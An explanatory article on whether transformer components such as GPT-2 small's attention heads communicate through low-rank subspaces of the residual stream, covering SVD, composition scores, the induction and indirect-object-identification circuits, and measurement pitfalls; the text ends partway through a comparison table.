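# Low-rank communication in transformers: do components exchange information through small subspaces of the residual stream?

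## How transformer components share the residual stream

A transformer is a neural network most commonly used to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a text. It turns the text into vectors, one for each token position, and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer contains attention heads, which carry information from one token position to another, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which transforms the information at each position separately using simple units called neurons. Each component adds its output to a shared running vector, the residual stream, and later components take their input from that vector rather than directly from one another.

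The transformer architecture lets any component affect any later one, but it doesn't show which effects matter. This complicates mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out a trained network's algorithm from its weights and activations. The low-rank communication hypothesis holds that what one component passes to another occupies only a few of the residual stream's many dimensions. Most of the evidence comes from small models, above all GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019. It has 12 layers of 12 attention heads each, a 768-dimensional residual stream, and heads with an internal width of 64.

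### A running sum

Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, gave this design the description that later work has taken over. GPT-2 small starts each position off with a vector for the token's identity plus a vector for its place in the text. Heads and MLPs then add vectors of their own. In the notation of Wang (2026), in *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, the stream at position *i*, at any depth in the network, is

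$$x_i = \mathrm{emb}(t_i) + \mathrm{pos}(i) + \sum_c \Delta_c(i)$$

where the sum runs over all earlier components *c*, and $\Delta_c(i)$ is the vector that component *c* adds at that position. Nothing here is an approximation. Constant bias terms aside, the final vector in GPT-2 small is the sum of two embeddings, 144 head outputs and 12 MLP outputs.

After a final normalisation, the model multiplies that vector by an unembedding matrix to get one score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. Matrix multiplication distributes over addition, so the logits also split into one contribution per component. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) gives this decomposition in full.

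The individual coordinates of the residual stream are not special. In the idealised linear picture, applying the same rotation to every matrix that reads from or writes to the stream leaves the model's behaviour unchanged. The literature therefore discusses directions and subspaces, and seldom individual coordinates.

Many neurons also share the stream's limited dimensions. A single MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. Elhage and colleagues estimated that halfway through a 50-layer model, 100 times as many neurons have written to the stream as it has dimensions, and equally many have yet to read from it. A vector added to the stream stays in the sum unless a later component adds its negative, and they saw hints that some attention heads and neurons do this.

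### What a head reads and writes

Take a destination position *d* and a source position *s* no later than *d*, with stream vectors $x_d$ and $x_s$. The head multiplies $x_d$ by a matrix $W_Q$ to get a query of 64 numbers, multiplies $x_s$ by a matrix $W_K$ to get a key of 64 numbers, and takes the dot product of the two. In a single expression, the attention score is

$$x_d^T W_{QK}\, x_s, \qquad W_{QK} = W_Q^T W_K.$$

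The head divides each score by the square root of its width, here 8. A softmax then turns the scores for all available source positions into positive weights $A_{ds}$ that sum to one. With those weights the head averages the source vectors, and it adds to the stream at *d*

$$h_d = W_{OV} \sum_s A_{ds}\, x_s, \qquad W_{OV} = W_O W_V.$$

Here $W_V$ reduces 768 numbers to 64, and $W_O$ expands them back to 768. The QK matrix determines where a head attends, and the OV matrix determines what it moves. These roles can be separated because, if a researcher records the attention weights on one run and holds them fixed, the head's output becomes a linear function of the stream. Elhage and colleagues pointed out that cutting a layer's large output matrix into one slice per head and adding up the results gives the same output as treating the heads as one block, which is how textbooks usually present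 them.

An MLP neuron reads from one direction in the residual stream and writes to a second. It takes the dot product of the stream with one fixed vector, applies a nonlinear function to the result, and adds a second fixed vector, scaled by the function's output, to the stream.

Before a component reads from the residual stream, layer normalisation subtracts the vector's mean, divides by its standard deviation, and applies learned scales and offsets. Every step except the division is a fixed affine map, which researchers can fold into the component's weights. The division rescales the whole vector by a number that depends on the input, so it changes the size of each contribution but not its direction.

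### Rank, subspaces and the singular value decomposition

In GPT-2 small, a head's OV matrix is 768 by 768, but its output is computed from only 64 intermediate numbers. Its rank, the number of independent directions its output can take, is therefore at most 64. The same limit applies to the QK matrix. A subspace is a set of vectors closed under addition and scaling, such as a plane through the origin in three-dimensional space. Each head therefore writes only within a subspace of the residual stream with at most 64 dimensions, and the information it moves depends only on the part of the stream that lies in another subspace of at most 64 dimensions.

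A stream of width 3 is enough to show the mechanics. Suppose a head's OV matrix is

$$M = \begin{pmatrix} -4 & 18 & 24 \\ 3 & 24 & 32 \\ 0 & 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The singular value decomposition (SVD) splits any matrix into paired input and output directions, each pair with a gain, its singular value. The input directions are perpendicular to one another, and so are the output directions. For *M* the result is

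$$M = 50\, u_1 v_1^T + 5\, u_2 v_2^T$$

with $v_1 = (0, 0.6, 0.8)$, $u_1 = (0.6, 0.8, 0)$, $v_2 = (1, 0, 0)$ and $u_2 = (-0.8, 0.6, 0)$. There are two terms, so *M* has rank two. An input along $v_1$ comes out along $u_1$ and fifty times as long. An input along $v_2$ comes out along $u_2$ and five times as long. An input along (0, 0.8, −0.6) comes out as zero: another component could write a huge vector in that direction without changing what this head moves.

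Projecting a vector onto a subspace gives the part of the vector that lies in that subspace. The dot product of $x = (2, 5, 5)$ with $v_1$ is 7, so the projection of *x* onto $v_1$ is $7v_1$, or (0, 4.2, 5.6). *M* maps that part to (210, 280, 0), while the rest of *x* contributes only (−8, 6, 0). For this input, deleting the weaker pair to leave a rank-one matrix would give almost the same output. But a vector that lies mostly along $v_2$ is scaled mainly by the small singular value, so the same deletion would remove nearly all of its output.

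*Talking Heads* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2024) applies this decomposition to the heads of GPT-2 small, splitting each matrix into 64 rank-one pieces. In its notation, 8.6.2 is piece 2 of head 6 in layer 8, with pieces numbered from zero.

### How one head feeds another

An earlier head *w* adds the vector $W_{OV}^w\, y$ to the stream, where *y* is the weighted average of the head's sources. A later head *r* can read this vector through its keys, queries or values.

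In K-composition, the vector lies at the source position and changes the key there, which adds the term $x_d^T W_{QK}^r W_{OV}^w\, y$ to the attention score. In the standard example, a previous-token head copies each token's identity one position forward, and an induction head uses that copy to find what came after an earlier occurrence of the current token.

In Q-composition, the vector is at the destination and changes the query, so the extra term is $(W_{OV}^w\, y)^T W_{QK}^r\, x_s$. In GPT-2 small, head 7.9 changes the queries of head 9.9 in this way, which steers head 9.9's attention away from a repeated name.

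In V-composition, the vector that the earlier head writes becomes part of what the later head moves, but doesn't change where the later head attends. Before the attention weighting, the later head's output from this vector is $W_{OV}^r W_{OV}^w\, y$. For example, head 3.0 marks a name as a repeat, and head 7.9 moves that mark to the end of the sentence. Elhage and colleagues call such a pair a virtual attention head, because two successive movements of information amount to one longer movement.

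In each case, a product of the reader's matrix and the writer's matrix determines what the reader receives from the writer. If the reader's matrix maps everything the writer can output to zero, the reader receives nothing, however large that output is.

### Superposition

Interpretability researchers use the word feature for a property of the input that a model represents, and they usually treat a feature as a direction or small subspace of the stream. A 768-dimensional stream has room for only 768 mutually perpendicular directions, and a language model could plausibly use far more features than that. Superposition is the idea that the model stores all of these features in directions that are only nearly perpendicular. Such directions are common in high-dimensional space. Two random directions in 768 dimensions have an average squared cosine of 1/768, which corresponds to an angle of about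 88 degrees.

*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Olah and colleagues, 2022) demonstrated the effect in small artificial networks and showed that a network can also compute on features in superposition. Superposition causes interference, because a component that reads one feature's direction also picks up a little of the neighbouring features. A network also may not represent every feature. In the toy models of *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025), trained on data with 1,000 dimensions, more frequent features tended to have longer vectors. The lengths clustered near one, for features the network in effect kept, or near zero, for those it dropped.

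### Circuits, ablation and patching

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) defines a circuit as a set of model components, and the connections between them, that is responsible for a particular behaviour. Researchers find circuits by intervening on the model and observing the effect on its output.

Ablation removes a component's contribution. Zero ablation replaces the component's output with zeros, which Wang and colleagues found noisy in practice. Zero is an arbitrary value, and later components may depend on the average output as a constant. They preferred mean ablation, which replaces the output with its average over a reference set of sentences.

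Activation patching replaces an activation in one run of a model with the corresponding activation from a run on another input. *PatchLens* (2026), a project that adapts interpretability methods for non-experts, gives an example. The model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris", and the experimenter stores its activations. The model completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". The experimenter then runs the Colosseum prompt again, but overwrites the activation at one layer and position with the one stored from the Eiffel Tower prompt. If the output shifts towards "Paris", that activation carried information about which landmark the prompt named. Both prompts are English sentences about a landmark's location, so the patch does not change that shared information. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, consider this control the method's advantage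 over ablation.

They also warn that the direction of the swap matters. Putting activations from a working prompt into a corrupted one tests whether they are sufficient to restore a behaviour, while the reverse swap tests whether the behaviour needs them. If an output requires both components A and B, restoring only one doesn't recover the output, but breaking only one destroys it. If either component is enough, restoring one recovers the output, and breaking only one leaves it intact.

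An ordinary patch affects everything downstream. Path patching, which Wang and colleagues introduced, confines the change to one route. They swap the sending head's output, freeze all other heads at their original outputs, and record what the receiving component computes from the resulting input. In a final run, they insert only that recorded value and let the rest of the model run normally. Subspace patching, a later refinement, replaces only the part of an activation that lies in a chosen subspace.

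### The induction circuit

Most of the evidence on low-rank communication comes from two circuits. The smaller one continues repeated sequences. If "Durs" was followed by "leys" earlier in a text, the circuit raises the logit of "leys" when "Durs" appears again.

Induction takes two heads in different layers. At the first "leys", a previous-token head attends to "Durs", one position back, and writes its identity into the residual stream. When "Durs" appears again, the induction head's query there matches the key at "leys", because that key now contains the information that "Durs" came just before. The induction head then attends to "leys", and its OV matrix copies that token towards the output. This use of an earlier head's output in a later head's key is called K-composition. A one-layer transformer of the usual design has no induction heads because it has no earlier head to change the key.

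Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, define an induction head as one that, on repeated sequences of random tokens, attends to the token that followed the current token's previous occurrence and raises that token's logit. They tested the two-layer explanation by altering the architecture so that each key could mix in the previous token's key. With this change, one-layer models learned to predict later tokens better from earlier context, an ability they otherwise largely lacked. Knocking out induction heads in small attention-only models removed almost all of this ability. For large models, they had only correlational evidence that induction heads were responsible for it.

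Later work has extended the ablations to somewhat larger models. In *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025), removing all induction heads reduced performance on a synthetic sequence task to chance in models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, and badly impaired it in a model with 3 billion. Removing the same number of other heads at random had little effect.

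Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, proved that the weights of a simplified transformer stay within a 19-dimensional subspace of weight space during training, and found that three of those dimensions account for the emergence of the induction head. Because these are dimensions of weight space, the result does not show how much of the residual stream the two heads use between them.

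### The indirect object identification circuit

The larger circuit handles indirect object identification (IOI), the task of completing "John and Mary went to the store. John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Wang and colleagues tested GPT-2 small across 100,000 such sentences. It gave the correct name a higher logit than the other name 99.3% of the time, and the average difference was 3.56. They found a circuit of 26 heads by path patching backwards from the logits.

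The circuit starts at the second "John". Duplicate-token heads (0.1, 3.0 and, less clearly, 0.10) attend from there to the first "John" and write a signal that the name is repeated and where it appeared before. Induction heads (5.5, 6.9 and, less clearly, 5.8 and 5.9) produce much the same signal by another route, with help from previous-token heads 2.2 and 4.11. Four inhibition heads (7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10) then attend from the last word of the prompt to the second "John" and move the signal to that last position, where the model makes its prediction. There the signal enters the queries of name-mover heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 and lowers their attention to "John". The name movers therefore attend mostly to "Mary", and they copy what they attend to.

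Wang and colleagues also tested what the inhibition heads transmit by patching in their outputs from sentences with the names replaced, the positions swapped, or both. The position where the repeated name first appeared and the identity of that name accounted for most of the result. If each is scored +1 when original and −1 when inverted, with the name scored 0 when it is unrelated, the logit difference is about 2.31 times the position score plus 0.99 times the name score, with a mean error of 7% of the normal logit difference. When both were inverted, the logit difference favored "John" about as strongly as it had originally favored "Mary".

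The circuit does not fully explain the model's behavior even on this one task. With everything else mean-ablated, it recovers 87% of the full model's logit difference. But a targeted search found sets of heads whose removal affected the circuit and the full model very differently, by up to 3.09 in logit difference. When Wang and colleagues knocked out all three name movers, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because backup heads took over the copying. They count eight backup heads in the circuit, along with two heads that push against the right answer. The circuit also leaves out the MLPs. Knocking out any single MLP after the first layer has little effect, but knocking out all of them at once makes the model fail.

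More recently, Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026) tested the link from inhibition heads to name movers in GPT-2 small by changing both ends of it (*What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*). Patching heads one at a time generally cannot show whether a head's measured effect would stay the same if another head also changed. When they held the name mover's output fixed, changing the inhibition head altered the name mover's effect on the logits by 2.62% of its typical size in the median run. A preregistered repeat on 24 new prompts also met their criteria. They still treat the result as exploratory because their comparison with control heads did not settle whether this link is special.

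## What the hypothesis claims and what would count against it

Elhage and colleagues described the residual stream as a communication channel with room for separate messages. A head's internal width is typically between a tenth and a hundredth of the stream's, so two heads can easily write to subspaces that don't interact. A layer can send different information to different later layers by placing it in different subspaces. They compared the stream's dimensions to memory or bandwidth, but did not say how many dimensions a single message takes.

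*Gears-Level Mental Models of Transformer Interpretability* (RowanWang, 2022), a forum post summarising how researchers then thought about transformers, describes this picture alongside another, in which the stream accumulates a draft of the model's prediction and each layer refines it. RowanWang thought both could be true. Neither implies that components communicate through few dimensions.

Merullo and colleagues stated the idea in a form that experiments could contradict. In the first explicit test of it, they asked whether attention heads communicate through signals in low-rank subspaces of the residual stream, and whether researchers can find those signals in the weights. They examined one case each of query, key and value composition in GPT-2 small. The results were mixed, with channels of one or two dimensions for queries and values but not for keys.

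### Four claims under one name

Someone who says that transformer components communicate through low-rank subspaces may mean any of four things.

The weakest claim is the width limit: a head in GPT-2 small can write to at most 64 dimensions. This is true by construction, even in an untrained network, so no measurement can support it. Two heads with random weights communicate faintly in all 64 dimensions. The matrix that carries the earlier head's output into the later head's queries, $(W_{QK}^r)^T W_{OV}^w$, almost certainly has rank 64, because a random 64-dimensional subspace contains no direction exactly perpendicular to everything the later head reads. The communication is faint because, on average, only 64/768, or one twelfth, of a random vector's squared length falls inside the later head's reading subspace.

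Trained heads have a similar background of nonzero overlap. Franco and Crovella (2024), in *Sparse Attention Decomposition Applied to Circuit Tracing*, found that most earlier heads in GPT-2 small write at least something into each later head's query or key subspace. So counting every direction with a gain above zero can't distinguish a working channel from this background.

A stronger claim is that a given pair of heads uses far fewer than 64 dimensions. This can be tested only after defining "uses" and deciding how much information the remaining dimensions may carry. A pair that needed 20 dimensions would be well under the 64-dimension limit, but it would be much harder to study one direction at a time than the one- and two-dimensional channels that Merullo and colleagues reported.

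Reuse is the claim that components communicate through the same few dimensions on different inputs. The weights don't change between inputs, so in one sense every channel is fixed, but which part of it the model uses can vary. For example, two heads might exchange information along one direction when a name repeats and along another inside a list. Franco and Crovella found that the singular vectors that mattered to a head's attention score depended on the input.

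The final claim, legibility, is that people can understand what a channel carries. Neither legibility nor narrowness implies the other. A previous-token head passes on a token's identity, which is easy to describe, but telling apart some 50,000 tokens plausibly takes many dimensions. A one-dimensional channel might mix several unrelated properties that no short description captures.

All four claims treat the attention head as the unit, which may be a mistake. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) split the weight matrices of a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters into rank-one pieces, trained so that only a few would matter on any one input. In the attention layers, these pieces typically spanned several heads. If channels are counted head by head, three heads that jointly write one signal are counted as three narrow channels, and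 a head that takes part in ten such pieces is counted as one fairly wide channel instead of ten narrow ones.

### Rank in the weights, the activations and the effect

Exact rank is too brittle for this work, since a little noise gives almost any matrix full rank. A common substitute is the participation ratio, which for a matrix with singular values $s_i$ is

$$\mathrm{PR} = \frac{\left(\sum_i s_i^2\right)^2}{\sum_i s_i^4}.$$

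Sixty-four equal gains give a participation ratio of 64, and a single nonzero gain gives 1. A channel with one gain of 10 and 63 gains of 1 has rank 64 but a ratio of 2.6. The ratio needs a baseline because a 64-by-64 matrix of independent Gaussian random numbers scores about 32, so a trained pair of heads that scored 25 would be poor evidence of narrowness.

Applied to the product of the reader's and the writer's matrices, the participation ratio measures rank in the weights. It describes what the pair would transmit if the writer's inputs pointed equally in all directions, which real inputs don't. To measure rank in the activations, a researcher runs the model on *N* prompts and records the vector $z_p$ that the reader receives from the writer on each prompt *p*. The eigenvalues $\lambda_i$ of

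$$C = \frac{1}{N}\sum_p z_p z_p^T$$

then take the place of the squared singular values, and the ratio becomes $(\sum_i \lambda_i)^2 / \sum_i \lambda_i^2$. A channel with 64 equal gains will look two-dimensional here if the writer's inputs only ever vary in two directions.

Measurements of the whole residual stream don't show how many directions any two components use to communicate. A component may depend on a direction that accounts for almost none of the variance and make no use of the largest one. RowanWang applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions of greatest variance, to the residual stream of GPT-2 small across its 12 layers. For a given prediction, one direction explained roughly 88% of the variance. *How Language Models Compress and Compare* (2026) tracks effective rank, another graded count of directions, at a bottleneck in Pythia-2.8B and Qwen2.5-7B. Attention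 raised it by 5.4% on average and the MLPs lowered it by 6.6%.

Even a signal that does reach the reader may have no effect. Softmax is insensitive to anything that raises the score of every source position by the same amount. A signal that shifts all of a head's scores together therefore leaves its attention unchanged, however large the shift. To measure rank in the causal effect, a researcher applies subspace patching to *k* dimensions of the signal and computes

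$$F(k) = \frac{\text{change in output from patching } k \text{ dimensions}}{\text{change in output from patching the whole signal}}.$$

The channel's causal dimension for that behaviour is the smallest *k* for which *F* reaches a chosen level, say 0.9. Patching the remaining dimensions should have little effect on the output. Without this check, a channel that held two copies of the same information, either of which was enough to change the output, would appear to have half its true dimension.

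### Low rank is not sparsity

Suppose a component adds exactly one of 64 perpendicular unit vectors, $e_1$ to $e_{64}$, to the stream on each prompt, and uses all of them equally often. Its output spans one dimension on any single prompt, but over all prompts the outputs fill 64 dimensions evenly, so the rank and the participation ratio are both 64. Keeping only two of the directions would preserve the signal on two prompts in 64 and lose it on the rest.

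This writer's output is sparse, meaning that only a few of its coordinates are nonzero in a suitable basis. Unlike rank, sparsity depends on the basis. Rotating the axes can give every $e_k$ 64 coordinates of size 1/8, some positive and some negative. Each message then has 64 nonzero coordinates instead of one, but the rank is still 1 on each prompt and 64 over all prompts. Conversely, a writer that only sends multiples of the vector whose 64 coordinates all equal 1/8 has rank 1 over all prompts but isn't sparse at all in that basis.

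The rank on a single prompt is uninformative in all these cases. A head adds one vector at each position, so its signal there has rank 1 on any prompt. Reporting this is no more informative than reporting that the head writes to at most 64 dimensions. A dimension count for a single prompt is meaningful only relative to a basis that the researcher had an independent reason to choose.

Franco and Crovella used the singular vectors of the reader's QK matrix to split each attention score into 64 terms. Their sparse decomposition hypothesis is that when a head detects something in a pair of low-dimensional subspaces, a distinct subset of those terms will be large. On IOI prompts in GPT-2 small, they typically needed 20 terms or fewer, and often just two or three. They say their method doesn't rely on the matrices having low rank. The 64-signal writer, for example, could produce perfectly sparse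 attention scores if its directions matched the reader's singular vectors, yet it would completely fail the narrowness claim.

A later experiment separated sparsity from low rank in a real model. Franco, Loughridge and Crovella (2026), in *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features*, randomly rotated the singular vectors of heads in Pythia-160M, which changes neither the singular values nor the rank. The sparsity that had emerged during training disappeared. In the original heads, the largest terms often came from some of the smallest singular values, so approximating the matrix by its strongest few directions would have discarded them.

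The distinction matters most for experiments on a single task. The 64-signal writer might use $e_1$ to mark repeated names and the other 63 directions for other purposes. An experiment on IOI sentences, which all contain a repeated name, would then find a one-dimensional channel, no matter how many sentences it included. That result would be correct for the task but would underestimate the dimension of the channel between the two heads. Varied text is needed to distinguish a narrow channel from a wide one that the task only partly uses.

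### Reasons to expect small channels

GPT-2 small has 9,504 pairs of heads in different layers. Giving each pair its own dimension would take more than twelve times as many dimensions as the residual stream's 768. This favors small channels but doesn't require them, because most pairs might exchange nothing useful and the others could share dimensions.

A more direct reason is that a narrower reader picks up less interference from everything else in the stream. A reader that takes in *k* directions picks up, on average, *k*/768 of the squared length of an unrelated vector, which is 8.3% for a reader using all 64 of its dimensions and 0.26% for one using two.

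Franco and colleagues demonstrated this pressure in a small artificial model that had to store 20 features in 10 dimensions and reconstruct them. Without an attention head, the model arranged the features in ten pairs, with the members of each pair pointing in opposite directions. Then they added a head and trained it to attend whenever one particular feature was present in the query token and another in the key token. Those two features became perpendicular to all the others, and the head's QK matrix had one large singular value after training. They also proved that, under a training target of this kind, the trained matrix has rank exactly one.

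But the number of singular vectors the head used depended on its training task. In a larger version with 100 features in 50 dimensions, they trained the head to respond to 20 pairs of features, and each pair aligned with its own singular vectors. Interference explains why a head would keep the features it uses apart from the rest, but not why a head in a language model would use only a few.

To support the idea that many messages are small, Elhage and colleagues gave examples such as whether a text is in the first, second or third person, or in the past, present or future tense. Two dimensions are more than enough to distinguish three cases. They considered ordinary attention heads unwieldy for such tasks because each head has a single attention pattern and dozens of dimensions for copying information.

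### Reasons to expect wide ones

Other messages, such as a copy of a token's identity, are large. In the simplified two-layer transformer that Muşat and colleagues analysed, induction uses only four subspaces of the residual stream, but each has one dimension for every token in the vocabulary plus one for every position. *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks* (2026) describes a similar accumulation of copies. After two heads have acted, the stream at one position is a sum of eight embeddings, four for tokens and four for positions. The heads have rotated the copied embeddings into separate subspaces, and a third head could use any of them to build its queries and keys. Both models are idealised and have room for whole embeddings. GPT-2 small has far more tokens than dimensions, so it must compress token identities, but these analyses give no reason to think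 that two dimensions would be enough.

Superposition is also a reason to expect wide channels. A writer with more than 64 features to pass on has to give them overlapping directions, and a reader that needs to tell them apart may need every available dimension. Franco and colleagues found some evidence that when a head in their artificial model has more features to handle than dimensions, the least important features share a pair of singular vectors.

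When several heads send the same message, the receiving component can get it in more dimensions than any single channel has. If four inhibition heads write the same message in four different directions, each channel is one-dimensional, but the name mover receives the message in four dimensions. Franco and Crovella found redundant paths between heads in their traces of GPT-2 small.

These arguments suggest that the number of dimensions a channel needs should depend on the information it carries. A mark that a name is a repeat, or a pointer to its position, could fit in one or two dimensions, but a token's identity would need more. That would fit the mixed result of Merullo and colleagues, in which the query and value channels carry marks and pointers and the key channel carries token identity.

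### What each claim predicts

Neuroscientists faced a similar problem when they studied how two visual areas of the macaque brain, V1 and V2, interact. In *Inter-area communication in the brain*, the thesis behind a 2019 paper in *Neuron*, Semedo (2018) measured how many patterns of V1 activity are needed to predict other neurons' activity as well as a full linear model can. Predicting V2 took 2.2 patterns on average, while predicting a second group of neurons within V1 took 3.5. Semedo called the small set of patterns that predicts V2 a communication subspace. V2 did not need fewer patterns because its own activity was simpler, since that activity had 5.0 dimensions, against 3.7 for the second V1 group. The same control in transformers is to check whether the signal between two heads has fewer dimensions than the writing head's output and the reading head's total input. Semedo's estimates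 also depended on sample size. With 100 trials instead of 400, the method found about one pattern for either target.

With that control included, the claims make the following predictions.

| Claim | What it predicts | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Width limit: a head writes to at most 64 dimensions | Nothing beyond the architecture | Nothing could |
| Narrowness: a given pair uses far fewer than 64 | On varied text, the signal has far fewer dimensions than the writer's output. Patching a few dimensions changes the output almost as much as patching the whole signal, and patching the rest does little. | *F*(*k*) climbs steadily over dozens of dimensions, or the signal is as wide as the writer's output |
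| Reuse: the same few dimensions serve on different inputs | Directions chosen from the weights or on one task also work on other tasks, and new kinds of prompt add few new directions | Each task needs its own directions, and together they approach 64 |
| Legibility: people can understand the signal | A description based on some prompts lets a person predict the signal on new prompts, and the effect of setting it by hand | The description fails on new prompts, or the same signal has unrelated effects in different contexts |

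A high participation ratio in the weights isn't evidence against narrow communication, because real inputs may use only a small part of what the weights allow. A low ratio doesn't prove that communication is narrow either, since inputs can line up with the weak directions, as they did in Pythia-160M.

Finding a wide channel between one pair of heads would refute the hypothesis for that pair, but most communication could still be narrow. Testing whether most of it is narrow requires a sample of pairs that researchers did not choose because they expected to find narrow channels. Merullo and colleagues studied heads in GPT-2 small whose roles were already known from earlier work, and they listed this reliance on prior knowledge as a limitation. Narrow channels between these heads show that the model's components can communicate this way, but not how often they do.

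## Finding channels in the weights

Researchers can look for channels without running the model. A head's weights determine which directions it can write to and how strongly it reads from each direction, so comparing two heads' weights shows whether one could pass information to the other. Because the search doesn't depend on a choice of prompts, it can cover heads whose role nobody knows.

### The composition score

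Elhage and colleagues introduced the measure on which most of this work builds. For a writer with matrix *W* and a reader with matrix *R*, the composition score is

$$C = \frac{\lVert RW\rVert_F}{\lVert R\rVert_F\,\lVert W\rVert_F}.$$

Here *W* is the earlier head's OV matrix. *R* is the later head's QK matrix for K-composition, that matrix's transpose for Q-composition, and the later head's OV matrix for V-composition. The Frobenius norm, written with a subscript *F*, is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. It measures how long the matrix's outputs typically are when its inputs favour no direction. The numerator measures how much passes through both matrices in turn, and the denominator removes the effect of their size.

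Wang, who calls the score the coupling coefficient, rewrote it as an average. Let $p_k$ be the share of the reader's total squared gain that belongs to its *k*-th input direction, $q_l$ the same share for the writer's *l*-th output direction, and $\theta_{kl}$ the angle between the two. Then

$$C^2 = \sum_{k,l} p_k\, q_l \cos^2\theta_{kl}.$$

The weights $p_k q_l$ add up to one, so $C^2$ is a weighted average of squared cosines. It is 0 when everything the writer can output is perpendicular to everything the reader takes in. It is 1 only if each matrix has a single direction and the two directions coincide. If one head writes to 64 directions and another reads from the same 64, all with equal gains, $C^2$ is only 1/64, because each write direction matches one read direction and is perpendicular to the other 63.

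$C^2$ therefore can't exceed the largest $p_k$ or the largest $q_l$. If a pair of heads has *C* = 0.5, each head must have at least a quarter of its squared gain in a single direction. So a high score is evidence of a narrow channel in the weights, but a low score doesn't rule one out.

To find the score expected by chance, Wang imagined rotating one head's directions at random while keeping its gains. The average $C^2$ is then exactly 1/*d*, where *d* is the width of the stream, whatever the gains are. In GPT-2 small that is 1/768, or 0.0013. The variance is also exact:

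$$\mathrm{Var}[C^2] = \frac{2}{(d-1)(d+2)}\left(\sum_k p_k^2 - \frac{1}{d}\right)\left(\sum_l q_l^2 - \frac{1}{d}\right).$$

Each sum of squared shares is one divided by that matrix's participation ratio, so the scores of narrower matrices vary more by chance. For two heads with 64 equal gains, the standard deviation of $C^2$ is 0.000026. For two neurons, which have one direction each, it is 0.0018, about 70 times as large. Wang computes a *z*-score by dividing the distance of each pair's $C^2$ from 1/*d* by that pair's standard deviation.

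### How the score misses a narrow channel

Suppose that a writer and a reader in a 768-dimensional stream each have 64 equal gains. They share exactly one direction, and their other 63 directions are oriented at random. Every $p_k$ and $q_l$ is 1/64, so each of the 4,096 pairs of directions has a weight of 1/4,096. The shared direction contributes one squared cosine of 1. The other 63 × 63 pairs have an average squared cosine of 1/767, which adds up to 5.17. The result is

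$$C^2 = \frac{1 + 5.17}{4096} = 0.0015.$$

A perfect one-dimensional channel has raised the score 16% above the chance value of 0.0013. This is 7.8 standard deviations above the mean for random rotations, but trained heads routinely differ from chance by more than that, so this pair would not stand out. Among the pairs in GPT-2 small that score significantly above chance, the median *z*-score is between 15 and 18, depending on the type of composition.

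When only the writer's shared direction is scored, it has all of the writer's weight, so $C^2$ is 1/64, or 0.0156, which is twelve times chance. The writer's other directions score about 0.0013 each. The score for the whole head is the average of these 64 scores, weighted by gain, so the one large value has little effect on it.

A different denominator doesn't solve the problem. *formalizing composition*, a forum post about what such a score should measure, describes a proposal by Nick Turner and Jack Strand to divide by the largest value the numerator could take, given the two heads' gains. Two heads then score 1 if their directions match in the same order of strength. But for any given pair, the change multiplies the actual score and the chance score by the same factor, so the squared score in the example is still only 16% above chance.

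### Splitting a head into rank-one parts

Merullo and colleagues ran into this problem in GPT-2 small. They knew from the IOI circuit which heads exchange information, but the composition scores of those pairs were not reliably higher than those of random heads. So they used the SVD to split each matrix into rank-one components and scored each one separately. Some components then stood out. Component 8.6.2, for example, scored five standard deviations above the average component of head 8.6 when paired with name mover 9.9. Heads 4.11 and 5.5, the pair they examined for K-composition, had no such outlier.

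Merullo and colleagues also used the method as a search tool. Starting from component 7.9.6, part of an inhibition head, they scored its connections to all earlier and later heads. Heads from the IOI circuit stood out more than they had in the scores for whole matrices. But they judged this by eye and started from a component they already knew to be important. The search shows that weights can help extend a partly known circuit, which is easier than finding one from nothing.

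The method can miss a channel that doesn't line up with the singular vectors. The SVD of the writer's matrix doesn't depend on the reader, so a channel between them may be spread across several components. The worked example is an extreme case because its gains are all equal. As *formalizing composition* points out, the singular vectors are then not unique, and an algorithm may return any 64 perpendicular directions that span the writer's subspace. If the shared direction is spread evenly over all of them, every component will score about 0.0015, and the channel will be as hard to see as before.

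Two gains in a trained model are very unlikely to be exactly equal, but if they are nearly equal, a small change in the weights can rotate their singular vectors a long way. If there is no outlier, the channel may therefore be wide, or it may be narrow and point in a direction between the components.

Position encoding can also make channels harder to find in the weights. GPT-2 adds a vector for each position to the residual stream, so each head has one fixed QK matrix. Many later models instead use rotary embeddings, which rotate queries and keys by an angle that depends on their position, so the matrix that connects a query to a key changes with the distance between the two tokens. Merullo and colleagues list this as an obstacle to scoring query and key composition. The rotation doesn't affect V-composition.

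### Comparing whole subspaces

Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira (2026), in *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel*, argue that the composition score depends too much on a few strongly amplified directions. They use a different fix, which ignores the gains and compares the whole 64-dimensional subspace that one head writes to with the whole subspace that another head reads to form its queries, keys or values.

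The comparison uses principal angles. The first is the smallest angle between any direction in one subspace and any direction in the other. The next is the smallest angle between directions perpendicular to those already chosen, and so on until there are 64 angles. The Projection Kernel is the sum of their squared cosines,

$$\mathrm{PK} = \sum_{i=1}^{64} \cos^2\theta_i.$$

If two subspaces share ten directions and are otherwise perpendicular, their kernel is 10. Two random 64-dimensional subspaces of GPT-2 small's residual stream have an average kernel of 64²/768, or 5.33, with a standard deviation of 0.11.

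Yamagiwa and colleagues also showed that the kernel equals $(64\,C)^2$, where $C$ is the composition score computed after replacing each matrix with the projection onto its subspace. These projections have equal gains in all 64 directions. The heads in the worked example already have equal gains, so the kernel does no better there than the plain score.

| Measure | Pair sharing one direction | Chance | Ratio |
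|---|---|---|---|
| Composition score, squared | 0.0015 | 0.0013 | 1.16 |
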